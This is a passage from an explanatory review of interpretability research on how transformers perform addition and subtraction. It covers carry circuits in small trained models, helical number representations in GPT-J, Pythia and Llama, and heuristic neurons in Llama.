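Applying this rule column by column gives the resolved carry, SVₙ = TriAdd(STₙ, SVₙ₋₁), which is always 0 or 1. Nothing carries into the units column, so if it sums to 9, its resolved carry is 0. Each answer digit except the leading one is Aₙ = (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10, and the leading digit is the resolved carry of the highest column.

The table shows these values for 555 + 448, in which the carry from the units passes through two columns.

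| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| Digit sum (SA) | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Three-valued carry (ST) | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry (SV) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The units column carries 1. The tens digits sum to 9, so whether that column carries depends on the units column. Adding the 1 makes 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1 to the hundreds column. The hundreds digits also sum to 9, so that column also leaves 0 and carries 1, which becomes the leading digit. The units digit is 3, so the answer is 1003.

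In 57 + 68, both columns carry for certain, so TriAdd has nothing to settle:

5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15, so SA = 1 and 5, and ST = SV = 1 and 1

leading digit 1, tens 1 + 1 = 2, units 5, which gives 125

Hardware designers use the same three-way distinction in carry-lookahead adders. As *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* explains, each column generates, kills or propagates a carry, and the circuit uses this to avoid passing the carry along one column at a time. TriAdd gives the same result however neighbouring columns are grouped. In 555 + 448, one can first combine the hundreds and tens into a single U and then bring in the units. This suits a transformer, which receives the digits from left to right and can start on the higher columns before it reaches the units.

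Quirke and colleagues mapped this process in a five-digit model. In 00555 + 00448, the model first computes a three-valued carry at the hundreds digit of the second number, getting U for that column. At the next digit it does the same for the tens. At the last digit it combines the tens and units into a resolved carry of 1. By the equals sign it has what it needs for the remaining columns, which are all zeros, and it produces the leading 0. At each later position it computes the digit sum for one column and adds the resolved carry from the column to its right.

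### Tests of the algorithm

To find out how widely this algorithm applies, Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Sixteen models only add, seven only subtract and 23 do both. The models have about 10 million parameters, and nearly all have two or three layers. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each operation they had learned. These include every two-layer addition model for numbers of up to 13 digits. The 14-digit model made 199 errors per million and the 15-digit model made 10.

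Many of the models made no errors in a million questions, which puts their true error rate below about 3.7 per million with 95% confidence. For five-digit numbers, this is a demanding test of cascades, because a carry from the units passes through all four other columns in about 45 of a million random sums. For 13-digit numbers, a million random sums would contain on average less than one carry that passes through seven or more columns. Random testing reveals little about such cases, so the researchers also wrote test questions by hand to cover them.

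High accuracy alone does not show which algorithm a model uses, so Quirke and colleagues examined the models' nodes, where a node is one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. For each sub-task, they specified which digits a node should attend to, which answer digits should change when they ablated it, and which types of question it should affect. They then searched every model for matching nodes. All 27 accurate models that can add had nodes for the digit sum and the three-valued carry of each column, in positions where the algorithm could use them.

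The outputs of the carry nodes support the idea of three values. When the researchers reduced these outputs in the five-digit model to their main directions of variation, the questions formed three clusters, one for columns that certainly carry, one for columns that certainly don't, and one for columns that sum to 9.

The algorithm also predicts the effects of particular ablations. One head, at the last digit of the second number, helps compute the resolved carry of the tens column. The hundreds digit and all higher digits may depend on that carry, but the tens and units digits do not. Ablating this head affected the four highest answer digits but not the tens and units digits.

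The researchers tested the carry more directly by patching. In worked examples, they replaced the activation that represents a carry with one from a sum with a different carry, and the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the part of the last layer that combines the carry with the digit sum switched abruptly at some point, as expected if it treats the carry as either 0 or 1. They observed this in addition models of five sizes and in a model that both adds and subtracts.

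In the circuit test described earlier, about a third of the five-digit model's nodes preserved 94% of its accuracy, so the main computation probably does not happen elsewhere in that model. Together, this test and the patching are strong evidence for the few models that the researchers studied closely. For most of the 27 models, the evidence is the search for matching nodes, which covers more models but is less conclusive.

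Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, independently found a similar procedure in networks with a different design. These networks add three-digit numbers whose sum is below 1,000 and produce all the answer digits at once, so the order of the digits does not matter. Two-layer networks learned to add perfectly from all six random initializations, but one-layer networks never did.

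In the two-layer networks, the first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more, with 9 as a special case. The attention heads in the second layer determine where a carry is needed, and the final MLP adds it. When Kruthoff ablated that MLP, digits that needed no carry were still correct at least 89% of the time. Digits that needed a carry were correct at most 14% of the time, and almost all the wrong ones were too low by exactly 1, because the network still added the digits but not the carry.

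This is good evidence that a separate part of a network can handle carrying, and that separating out the 9s is not unique to the models of Quirke and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about long cascades, because when three-digit numbers add up to less than 1,000, a carry can pass through at most one column that sums to 9. Kruthoff reached the same conclusion for four-digit sums, where a carry can pass through two such columns.

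### What differs between the models

Models that share this basic algorithm can differ in many details. In one six-digit model, two attention heads together compute each digit sum. The nodes for the three-valued carries appear in no obvious order, and the tens column is represented twice. The model also computes simple carries, although the three-valued carries already contain that information. Another accurate model may perform the same sub-tasks in other heads or at other positions.

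Some of this redundancy may be left over from training. In the five-digit model that the researchers mapped in detail, the resolved carry of the tens column is available before the equals sign. But when the model reaches the hundreds digit, it works out the carry again from the two tens digits and uses the earlier value only where the two carry values disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model first learned the simple carry, which was enough for about 90% accuracy, and later learned to use the additional information.

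Longer training can remove part of the redundancy, so the size of a circuit depends partly on when training stops. Two five-digit models were trained with the same random seed, one for 15,000 steps and the other for 40,000. Neither made an error in a million sums, but the first used 30 attention-head nodes and the second used 22.

The random seed may also affect accuracy. For numbers of seven or more digits, the researchers trained only one addition model of each size. The 14-digit model made about 20 times as many errors as the 15-digit one, but with a single run of each, we can't tell whether the task or an unlucky seed caused the difference. Two six-digit subtraction models with the same design and length of training also had very different error rates, 2 per million and 3,889 per million.

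The account is also less complete for MLPs than for attention heads. The researchers inferred what many of the heads do from clusters in their outputs, but had no comparable method for the MLPs. In some places they could not tell whether an MLP outputs two values or three, and slightly different versions of the algorithm would fit the observations equally well. They ran their version as an ordinary computer program on a million sums without an error, which confirms that the procedure adds correctly but not that the model follows every step.

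### Subtraction with the addition nodes

Subtraction has a counterpart to each part of the addition algorithm. Each column has a digit difference modulo 10 instead of a digit sum, and it may borrow from the column to its left instead of carrying. A column always borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and never borrows if it is larger. If the two digits are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right borrows from it.

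In 642 − 245, for example, the units column borrows because 2 is smaller than 5. The tens digits are both 4, so that column is uncertain, and it borrows only because the units column borrows from it. The hundreds column does not need to borrow. Modulo 10, the digit differences are 4, 0 and 7, and subtracting the borrows leaves 3, 9 and 7, so the answer is 397.

To see whether a network would reuse its addition circuit, Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger untrained one, then trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. One such model used 96 nodes, 48 of them from the original addition model. Of those 48, 42 still helped with addition, 40 with subtractions that have a positive answer, and 29 with subtractions that have a negative answer.

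Many nodes therefore perform more than one calculation. A node that originally added the two digits in a column now also subtracts each digit from the other, and it outputs information about all three results for any pair of digits. Other heads attend to the plus or minus sign in the question and to the sign of the answer, which together determine which result is relevant.

The researchers found that the selection of the right result is spread over many dimensions of the activations, and they found no single direction that switches between addition and subtraction. Before these experiments, they had thought that the MLPs simply selected the right result. Both operations share the part of the last layer that combines a column's result with its carry or borrow.

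Subtraction is harder in another way, because the model has to write the sign of the answer before any digits. To do this, it has to determine which number is larger by finding the first position where their digits differ. One model also makes a rough guess from the first digit of the question, because the answer is more likely to be positive if that digit is 8 or 9. The guess is sometimes wrong, which makes a very low loss harder to reach, but the model still uses it.

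The addition circuit can change even when the model reuses it for subtraction. The researchers tried to preserve it by restoring the original weights every 100 training steps. A six-digit model made 8 subtraction errors per million when they restored only the useful heads, and a similar model made 3,120 when they also restored the useful MLPs. These are single runs of models with different numbers of heads, but they suggest that the MLPs have to change more than the heads when a network learns to subtract.

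In six- and eight-digit models that both add and subtract, the nodes the researchers mapped were sufficient for addition but not for subtraction. The map was missing several heads in the last layer that deliver borrows. A search that ablates one node at a time can overlook these heads because they are redundant. When the researchers put back a small group of them, subtraction worked again.

### Training conditions and digit order

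The input format makes these models easier to interpret than a language model. Every digit is a separate token, and the leading zeros keep each digit place, such as the hundreds, at the same position. A head can therefore learn to attend to the two hundreds digits by position alone, whereas a model processing ordinary text would first have to determine where each number starts and how long it is.

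The researchers also generated new questions at every training step. A five-digit model trains on at most a few million of the 10 billion possible sums, so memorizing individual answers helps little. Fresh data is not essential for short numbers, though, since Kruthoff's networks learned a carry procedure from repeated passes through a fixed set of sums.

Adding more cascades to the training data was probably the most important choice for teaching a network to handle them. Cascades are rare in random sums, so learning a separate procedure for them would reduce the loss only slightly. Quirke and colleagues enriched 60% of their training data with cascades and other edge cases, which reduced the loss. Enrichment had not reduced the loss of the one-layer model, so the network seems to need both enough examples of cascades and a design that can handle them.

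Even a small transformer trained on a narrow task may be hard to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer transformers that add two-digit numbers correctly, each with one attention head per layer. In the ordinary network, attention is spread over many positions. The other network was trained to use few attention connections. Its first layer attends to the digits it has to add, and its second layer attends to the carry only when there is one.

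The learned procedures also depend on the length of the numbers. Kruthoff's networks trained only on three-digit sums got 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right, even when the input had room for the extra digits. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data raised accuracy on six-digit sums to nearly 100%. Kruthoff suspects that these examples let the network extend components that it develops early in training and would otherwise lose as it specializes in three-digit sums.

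Before researchers worked out these circuits, Lee and colleagues measured how much easier addition is to learn when the answer's digits are reversed. Networks trained on ordinary three-digit sums levelled off slightly above 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 examples, whereas networks trained on reversed answers needed only about 2,500 examples to add perfectly.

The later results show that addition in the ordinary digit order can be learned, though it is harder. Lee and colleagues' networks were about as large as Quirke and colleagues' and had more layers, but they trained on thousands of different sums instead of millions, and their ordinary format did not pad the numbers to a fixed length. Lee and colleagues balanced the number of carries in their training data, which improved accuracy, but this is not the same as adding many long cascades of carries.

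Writing the lowest digit first lets the network use its own output to keep track of carries. In 555 + 448, it writes 3 and then 0. The two tens digits sum to 9, so the 0 means that a carry came into that column and another went out. To get the hundreds digit, the network needs the current column, the previous column and the digit it has just written, so it never has to resolve a whole cascade of carries in one step.

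This makes extremely small adders possible. Papailiopoulos, who also worked on the reversed-answer experiments, runs AdderBoard, a public contest to find the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The rules allow reversed digits and require at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums. The leaderboard lists a network with 62 trained parameters and one with 10 parameters that its designer set by hand. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research agent designed a network with 5 parameters. It has one layer and two attention heads, and it answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. It can carry only because the digits it has written become part of its input.

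These networks have far fewer parameters than the 10 million or so in the models of Quirke and colleagues, but they use a different circuit. The contest rules let the designer choose a format in which each step is easy. The hand-set networks show only that a solution exists, not that training would find it. A circuit that resolves carries before writing the first digit is closer to what a pretrained model would need, because such models usually write the most significant digit first.

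Kruthoff looked for the carry procedure in three 7-billion-parameter language models and found similar attention patterns and a similar separation of column sums, but calls this evidence only suggestive. Carrying errors made up 64% of the wrong answers to four-digit sums in one of these models, Llemma, and 74% in another, Zephyr. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that the algorithm they found in the small models they trained transfers to large language models.

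## Helical number representations in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Toy networks trained on modular addition place each number on several circles and combine the angles. If pretrained models add in a similar way, their vectors for numbers should contain circles, and the angles of the sum should appear at the equals sign before the model produces its answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested both predictions and concluded that pretrained models use a form of the Clock algorithm.

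The experiments used three openly available models: GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, Pythia with 6.9 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The problems were all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. Each model has a single token for every number up to 198, the largest possible answer, so it has to produce the whole answer in one pass. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The models did clearly worse without a short instruction before the sum, such as "Output ONLY a number." Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, whose MLP neurons have the standard design, with one input direction each. Llama's neurons have two, which makes them harder to interpret.

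### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on 360 consecutive numbers and examined the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different periods, showed strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the direction in which the vectors vary most also followed the size of the number in a nearly straight line. The researchers therefore modelled the vector for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

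a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark used linear regression at every layer to fit a separate direction in the residual stream for each function. A circle and a line form a helix, because a point moves along the line as it goes around the circle. Here four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix, or simply a helix. The table shows where 57, 68 and 125 lie on it.

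| | 57 | 68 | 57 and 68 added | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 205.2° | 244.8° | 450°, or 90° | 90° |
| Linear part | 57 | 68 | 125 | 125 |

All four circles return to their starting point after 100 steps, so only the linear part can distinguish 125 from 25. This part can be imprecise because 25 and 125 are far apart and the circles already distinguish 125 from 124 and 126.

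The choice of periods involved some judgement. The peak at period 2 disappeared when the researchers analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They included period 100 partly because that component was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The straight line also breaks at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit inputs differently, so they fitted only operands from 0 to 99. The Fourier analysis suggests which features to look for, but testing whether the model uses them requires interventions.

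### Patching the helix into GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, for example copying the vector for 57 into a run on 31 + 68 and measuring how much the logit of 125 rises. They did this at every layer, averaging over 100 pairs of prompts. At the best layer, copying the real vector raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34. They then copied in the fitted helix instead, which should raise the logit less if the helix leaves out information that GPT-J needs.

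The helix raised the logit by 7.21, or 86% of the full effect, using nine of the 4,096 dimensions. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which selects the directions in which the vectors vary most. Nine of these directions raised the logit by 6.13. The helix therefore captures what GPT-J uses for addition better than a summary of the same size that doesn't assume circles. A nine-term polynomial in a raised the logit by only 3.09, so a smooth curve through the numbers is not enough.

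The four circles without the linear part reached 6.83, only slightly less than the full helix. The circle with period 100 already distinguishes all the operands from 0 to 99, so this result does not show that size is unimportant for addition. Over that range, the directions for the linear part and the sine of period 100 also overlap, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

Several controls make it unlikely that the helix fits by chance. The researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, and it did better than PCA. When they fitted it to the numbers in shuffled order, patching it in had no useful effect. Removing the helix directions from the stream hurt addition about as much as removing the entire vector. They also fitted a helix with period 100 to all the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the numbers that do onto it. Each landed roughly in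 the right place; 93, for example, fell between 89 and 95.

The helix is a less complete description for other tasks. The table gives the rise in the correct answer's logit for six tasks.

| Task | Full vector | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a ÷ 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
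| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

On the last three tasks, the helix does worse than PCA. The final task requires no calculation because GPT-J only has to repeat a, yet the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect. The vector for a number must therefore contain usable information about the number that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark draw a similar conclusion and limit their claim to addition.

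### From two helices to one answer

The proposed mechanism in GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0 to 27, has four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at the operand's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, possibly with help from a few heads.
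4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few late heads, convert that helix into logits.

The main evidence for a helical representation of the sum comes from the last token, where Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector with a helix fitted to a + b. At some layers, this preserved the answer better than using 27 PCA directions did, although the helix uses only nine functions.

The researchers patched growing sets of attention heads at the last token. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these attend to the operands and output the operands' helices, mainly for later MLPs to use. Five attend to the last token itself, mostly in layers 24 to 26, and write the helix of the sum directly to the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. Replacing the outputs of the 20 heads with helices that match these roles preserved almost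 80% of the heads' combined effect.

The MLPs matter more than the attention heads. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs gave 95% of the effect of patching them all. Each MLP's effect was split into a direct effect on the logits and an indirect effect through later components. In layers 14 to 18, most of the effect is indirect, and the helix for the sum fits the MLP outputs better with each layer. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and the direct effect grows, as expected if these layers are converting the helix into scores for particular tokens.

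The inputs to individual neurons show the same division. Using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect, Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons, or 1% of the total. When they replaced all the others with their average activations, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They then fitted each selected neuron's preactivation, its value before the nonlinear function, with this formula:

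preactivation = a linear term and four cosines (periods 2, 5, 10 and 100) for each of a, b and a + b

The fitted values gave about 75% of the accuracy of the neurons' real preactivations. The fits depend mainly on the terms for a and b in layers 14 to 18, and on the terms for a + b in layers 19 to 27.

A preactivation is only a weighted sum of the coordinates of the residual stream. No weighted sum of waves in a and waves in b can produce a wave in a + b, because that requires multiplication or some other nonlinear operation. If the later neurons respond to waves in a + b, earlier components must already have computed them. This shift in the neuron fits therefore places the key step in the middle layers, but it doesn't show how the model performs that step.

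### Noise and errors of ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J adds with circles rather than with the line in its representation because the line is too noisy. In a test they describe as preliminary, they fitted a line to the vectors for 0 to 99, using the first 50 PCA directions. The fit was very good (R² = 0.997), but adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. To add 57 and 68 on a line, the model has to locate the result to within half a unit. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, which leaves more room for error.

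GPT-J's errors also fit a periodic representation. When its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. For 57 + 68, those answers would be 115 and 135. If the model scored candidates as the one-layer Clock does, with equal weight on the four circles, the correct answer would score 4. The candidates 115 and 135 match it on three circles and are 36 degrees away on the fourth, so they would score 3.81. The neighbours 124 and 126 would score only 1.12.

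GPT-J's actual logits are less regular than this, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark decomposed them into waves, 10 was the most common leading period. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers that are 10 too low are more common than answers that are 10 too high.

A digit-by-digit adder that forgot a carry would also turn 125 into 115. If GPT-J's errors had this cause, the answers that are 10 too low should come mostly from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. The researchers found no significant tendency of this kind, although there were enough of these errors, several hundred, for a strong one to be visible. The errors seem to have a different cause, probably in the step from the helix to the logits.

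### Comparison with the one-layer Clock

GPT-J and the one-layer networks of Nanda and colleagues both represent numbers by sines and cosines with several periods, and in both, attention brings the operands together at the last token. Their individual neurons are also similar. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the first-layer neurons of toy networks are well described by one wave in a plus one wave in b, regardless of the type of attention. The neurons in GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 depend on similar terms, but a single neuron can combine several periods. In a post that accompanies the paper, Kantamneni calls the two algorithms roughly the same and sees this as a reason to hope that what we understand about small models can scale to larger ones.

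The toy networks learned arbitrary frequencies that varied with their starting weights. In GPT-J, the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so they match the way people write numbers. From the toy result alone, one could have predicted circles in GPT-J but not these periods.

Ordinary addition also has no wraparound. The one-layer Clock computes the answer from the circles alone, so it has no counterpart to the linear part of the helix.

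Because the sums do not wrap around, the task itself does not require circular representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained directly on three-digit addition with one token per number. Their learned representations varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and with one optimizer, the model generalized under one seed but not under another. The paper's explanation is that sums of the form a + b = c look the same modulo 1,000 as modulo 1,111, so the data do not favour any particular period. If that is right, the demands of single-token addition do not explain why GPT-J, Pythia and Llama share base-10 periods.

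In the one-layer network, two attention heads compute some of the products, whereas GPT-J builds the sum gradually over several layers. Of GPT-J's important heads, only the four with mixed roles might help build the sum.

### The step nobody isolated

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the same trigonometric identities as the one-layer Clock, but they could not isolate the multiplication. Their experiments show that the relevant MLPs receive helices for a and b and output a helix for a + b. Yip and colleagues derived a similar missing step for toy networks, but no comparable derivation exists for GPT-J.

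This gap matters because the Clock is not the only procedure that can turn circles for a and b into circles for a + b. Networks that use the Pizza algorithm also produce sines and cosines of a + b, so a good fit to the helix of the sum is consistent with both. The two should behave differently when the operands lie opposite each other on a circle, as 52 and 67 do for period 10, because the basic Pizza signal vanishes there. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite the Pizza algorithm as evidence that even small networks have many possible solutions, and they allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a language model combines. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-J represents both the operands and their sum as helices, and the Clock is a plausible account of how it computes the sum.

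The account also fits Llama, the best of the three models at addition, less well than it fits GPT-J or Pythia. Patching in a helix at the operand's token works in all three models, but patching in the helix of the sum at the last token has less effect in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the likely reason is Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. They also note that other researchers, who proposed a rival account based on heuristics, had found neurons in a Llama model with activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

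These results all concern numbers that are single tokens. A model such as Gemma 2, which splits numbers into digits, needs a further procedure to combine them. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a different arrangement when Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time. The model's last-layer vectors form ten clusters, one for each output digit, and within each cluster they are ordered by the carry from the columns to the right. Last-layer vectors are likely to cluster by output token anyway, so this does not rule out circles earlier in the model. It does show that a helix for the whole sum does not fully describe longer addition.

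### Later tests of the helix

Later work supports the periodic representation more clearly than it supports the Clock. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. All eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies, while their embeddings of other word pieces did not agree in this way. They also trained probes built from sine waves to read numbers from the internal vectors of six models. In most cases, the probes were more than 90% accurate on numbers left out of the probes' training, though they did worse in the first and last layers.

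They then tried to correct wrong answers by moving a model's activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. With the best settings, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. This shows that later layers can use a number in this form, including for operations where Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did relatively poorly. It is not a way to make models calculate better, because the intervention supplies the correct answer.

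Štefánik and colleagues call the representations almost perfectly universal, but there is at least one known exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like number embeddings in a range of open models but not in OLMo 2 32B. Štefánik and colleagues did not include that model in their comparison because hardware limits led them to leave out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

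Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the shape that vectors form at the equals sign when GPT-J, Pythia and Llama do two-digit addition and multiplication. For 108 quantities, such as the operands, the carry and the digits of the answer, they compared six shapes with a smooth curve at each of five layers. The evidence was strong enough to identify one shape in 338 cases. In all of them, the shape was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles. They regard this as a refinement of the helix. None of their six shapes has four periods, so they did not test the full helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark against these alternatives.

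A circle for one quantity may exist only because the model represents a related one. In 57 + 68, for example, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on the 7 and the 8, so a circle for the answer's 5 might be a by-product of circles for those digits. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by removing the directions for related quantities and checking whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases, and they classified the other 81% as inherited from the related quantities.

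This test is strict because almost every quantity in arithmetic depends on others, and inherited shapes affected the output about as often as other shapes did. Changing only the directions that a shape occupies had about 61% of the effect of changing everything the probe had found, so the shapes matter to the output. But only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all the researchers' tests. Finding a helix for a quantity at the equals sign is therefore not enough to conclude that the model computes with that quantity.

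The most direct progress on the missing step comes from Llama, where the original evidence was weakest. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B combines the operands largely in the MLP of layer 18. They recovered circles for the sum with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and identified 28 of the layer's neurons (0.2%) that write to them. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on two-number sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the layer's other neurons to zero left accuracy at 86%. Most of the additional errors involved two large operands, so the researchers may have missed some neurons with long periods.

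The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron in a group contributes a vector in the plane of that period's circle, and the total of these vectors points to the angle that represents the answer. For 57 + 68, the total for the period-10 group should point to 180 degrees, which represents a last digit of 5. This is close to what the Clock hypothesis predicts, and it makes the case for circular computation in Llama much stronger than it was in 2025.

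Gated neurons could in principle perform the Clock's multiplication directly, with one reading for each operand. But in ordinary addition, both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both operands, so the products in the trigonometric identity do not correspond to single neurons. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the circles ten times their normal size to steer the model reliably to a different sum. Because of this, they call their account "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the work from Goodfire, the interpretability company where they did it.

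## Heuristic neurons in Llama and Pythia

On the Clock account, GPT-J and Pythia apply one procedure to every sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the same two models, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. A heuristic here is a rule that narrows down the answer without determining it. In their account, many MLP neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it.

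The prompts looked like "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300, any of the four basic operators, and a single-token answer. They included no instructions or worked examples, so that the circuit would contain only components that do arithmetic. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of the addition prompts right. The main experiments gave similar results in the other three models.

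### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching on 100 correctly answered prompts per operator. They paired each prompt with a random one, for example 226 − 68 with 21 + 17, and patched one attention head or MLP at a time. They scored each component by its effect on the probabilities of both answers:

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer (158), r′ is the other prompt's answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. The score is high if patching makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

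Addition needs only six of Llama's attention heads, while multiplication needs 20. For addition, one head in layer 16 attends to the first operand, one in layer 15 to the second, and one in layer 2 to the operator. Each of these three heads copies information about a single token to the equals sign.

The MLPs have larger effects. The first MLP processes each operand separately and adds information about the number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers that end in 8, and another to numbers near 17 or 170. The middle and late MLPs work at the equals sign, after attention has brought the operands together. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at that position and from layer 16 onwards.

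To test the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the right answer's logit divided by the largest logit, and "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operators and 0.97 on addition. NL reaches 1 only when the right answer has the highest logit, so an average below 1 means that the circuit ranked another token first on some prompts, but the scores are not the share of prompts it got right.

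This circuit still contains every MLP, and each MLP in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched the neurons one at a time and ranked them by effect. For each operator, keeping the top 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers was enough for high faithfulness. These 3,200 neurons are about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers. The sets for two different operators share 54% of their neurons on average, so the researchers treated each operator separately.

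### What the neurons respond to

For each of these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation for every pair of operands on a grid. Many grids showed a recognizable pattern. When the task is addition, for example, a neuron that responds to a range of results produces a diagonal band, because all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. The researchers also used the logit lens, which compares each neuron's output direction with the directions of the number tokens, to see which answers the neuron promotes.

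They defined five types of heuristic. The examples are all neurons in Llama 3 8B.

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Addition, layer 31: favours answers from 250 to 259 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Addition, layer 17: both operands leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Addition, layer 31: the result ends in 64 |
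| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Subtraction, layer 30: favours the answer 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Division, layer 24: the result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A direct heuristic depends on both operands and raises the logits of matching answers, while an indirect heuristic depends on one operand and often feeds later layers instead of favouring particular answers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to small operands, but the number tokens it favours most include 922, 169 and 322. If it helps with addition, it probably does so through later neurons.

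### How weak votes select 125

Suppose that 57 + 68 activates five neurons with direct heuristics, and that each neuron adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its pattern. The neurons are hypothetical, but Nikankin and colleagues found patterns of these types.

| Pattern of the result | 125 | 123 | 124 | 115 | 135 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 120 and 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
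| Between 100 and 130 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each pattern fits many numbers, but only 125 fits all five. Its lead over 123 is 1, so it is about 2.7 times as probable. With three neurons for each pattern, the lead would be 3, and 125 would be about 20 times as probable. The real neurons contribute unequal amounts, and some respond to only part of their pattern.

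The table doesn't show how a neuron detects a result that ends in 5. Such a neuron has to fire for 57 + 68 and 56 + 69 but not for 57 + 69, so it needs information about how the two last digits combine. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later neurons build on simpler patterns from earlier layers, but they do not trace these connections.

### Sorting the neurons into types

Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons automatically, since sorting thousands by eye would be slow and subjective. To test whether a neuron implements the heuristic "the result ends in 5", their procedure first counts the prompts whose results end in 5. If there are k of them, it takes the k prompts that activate the neuron most. The procedure assigns the neuron to the heuristic if at least 60% of these prompts have results ending in 5.

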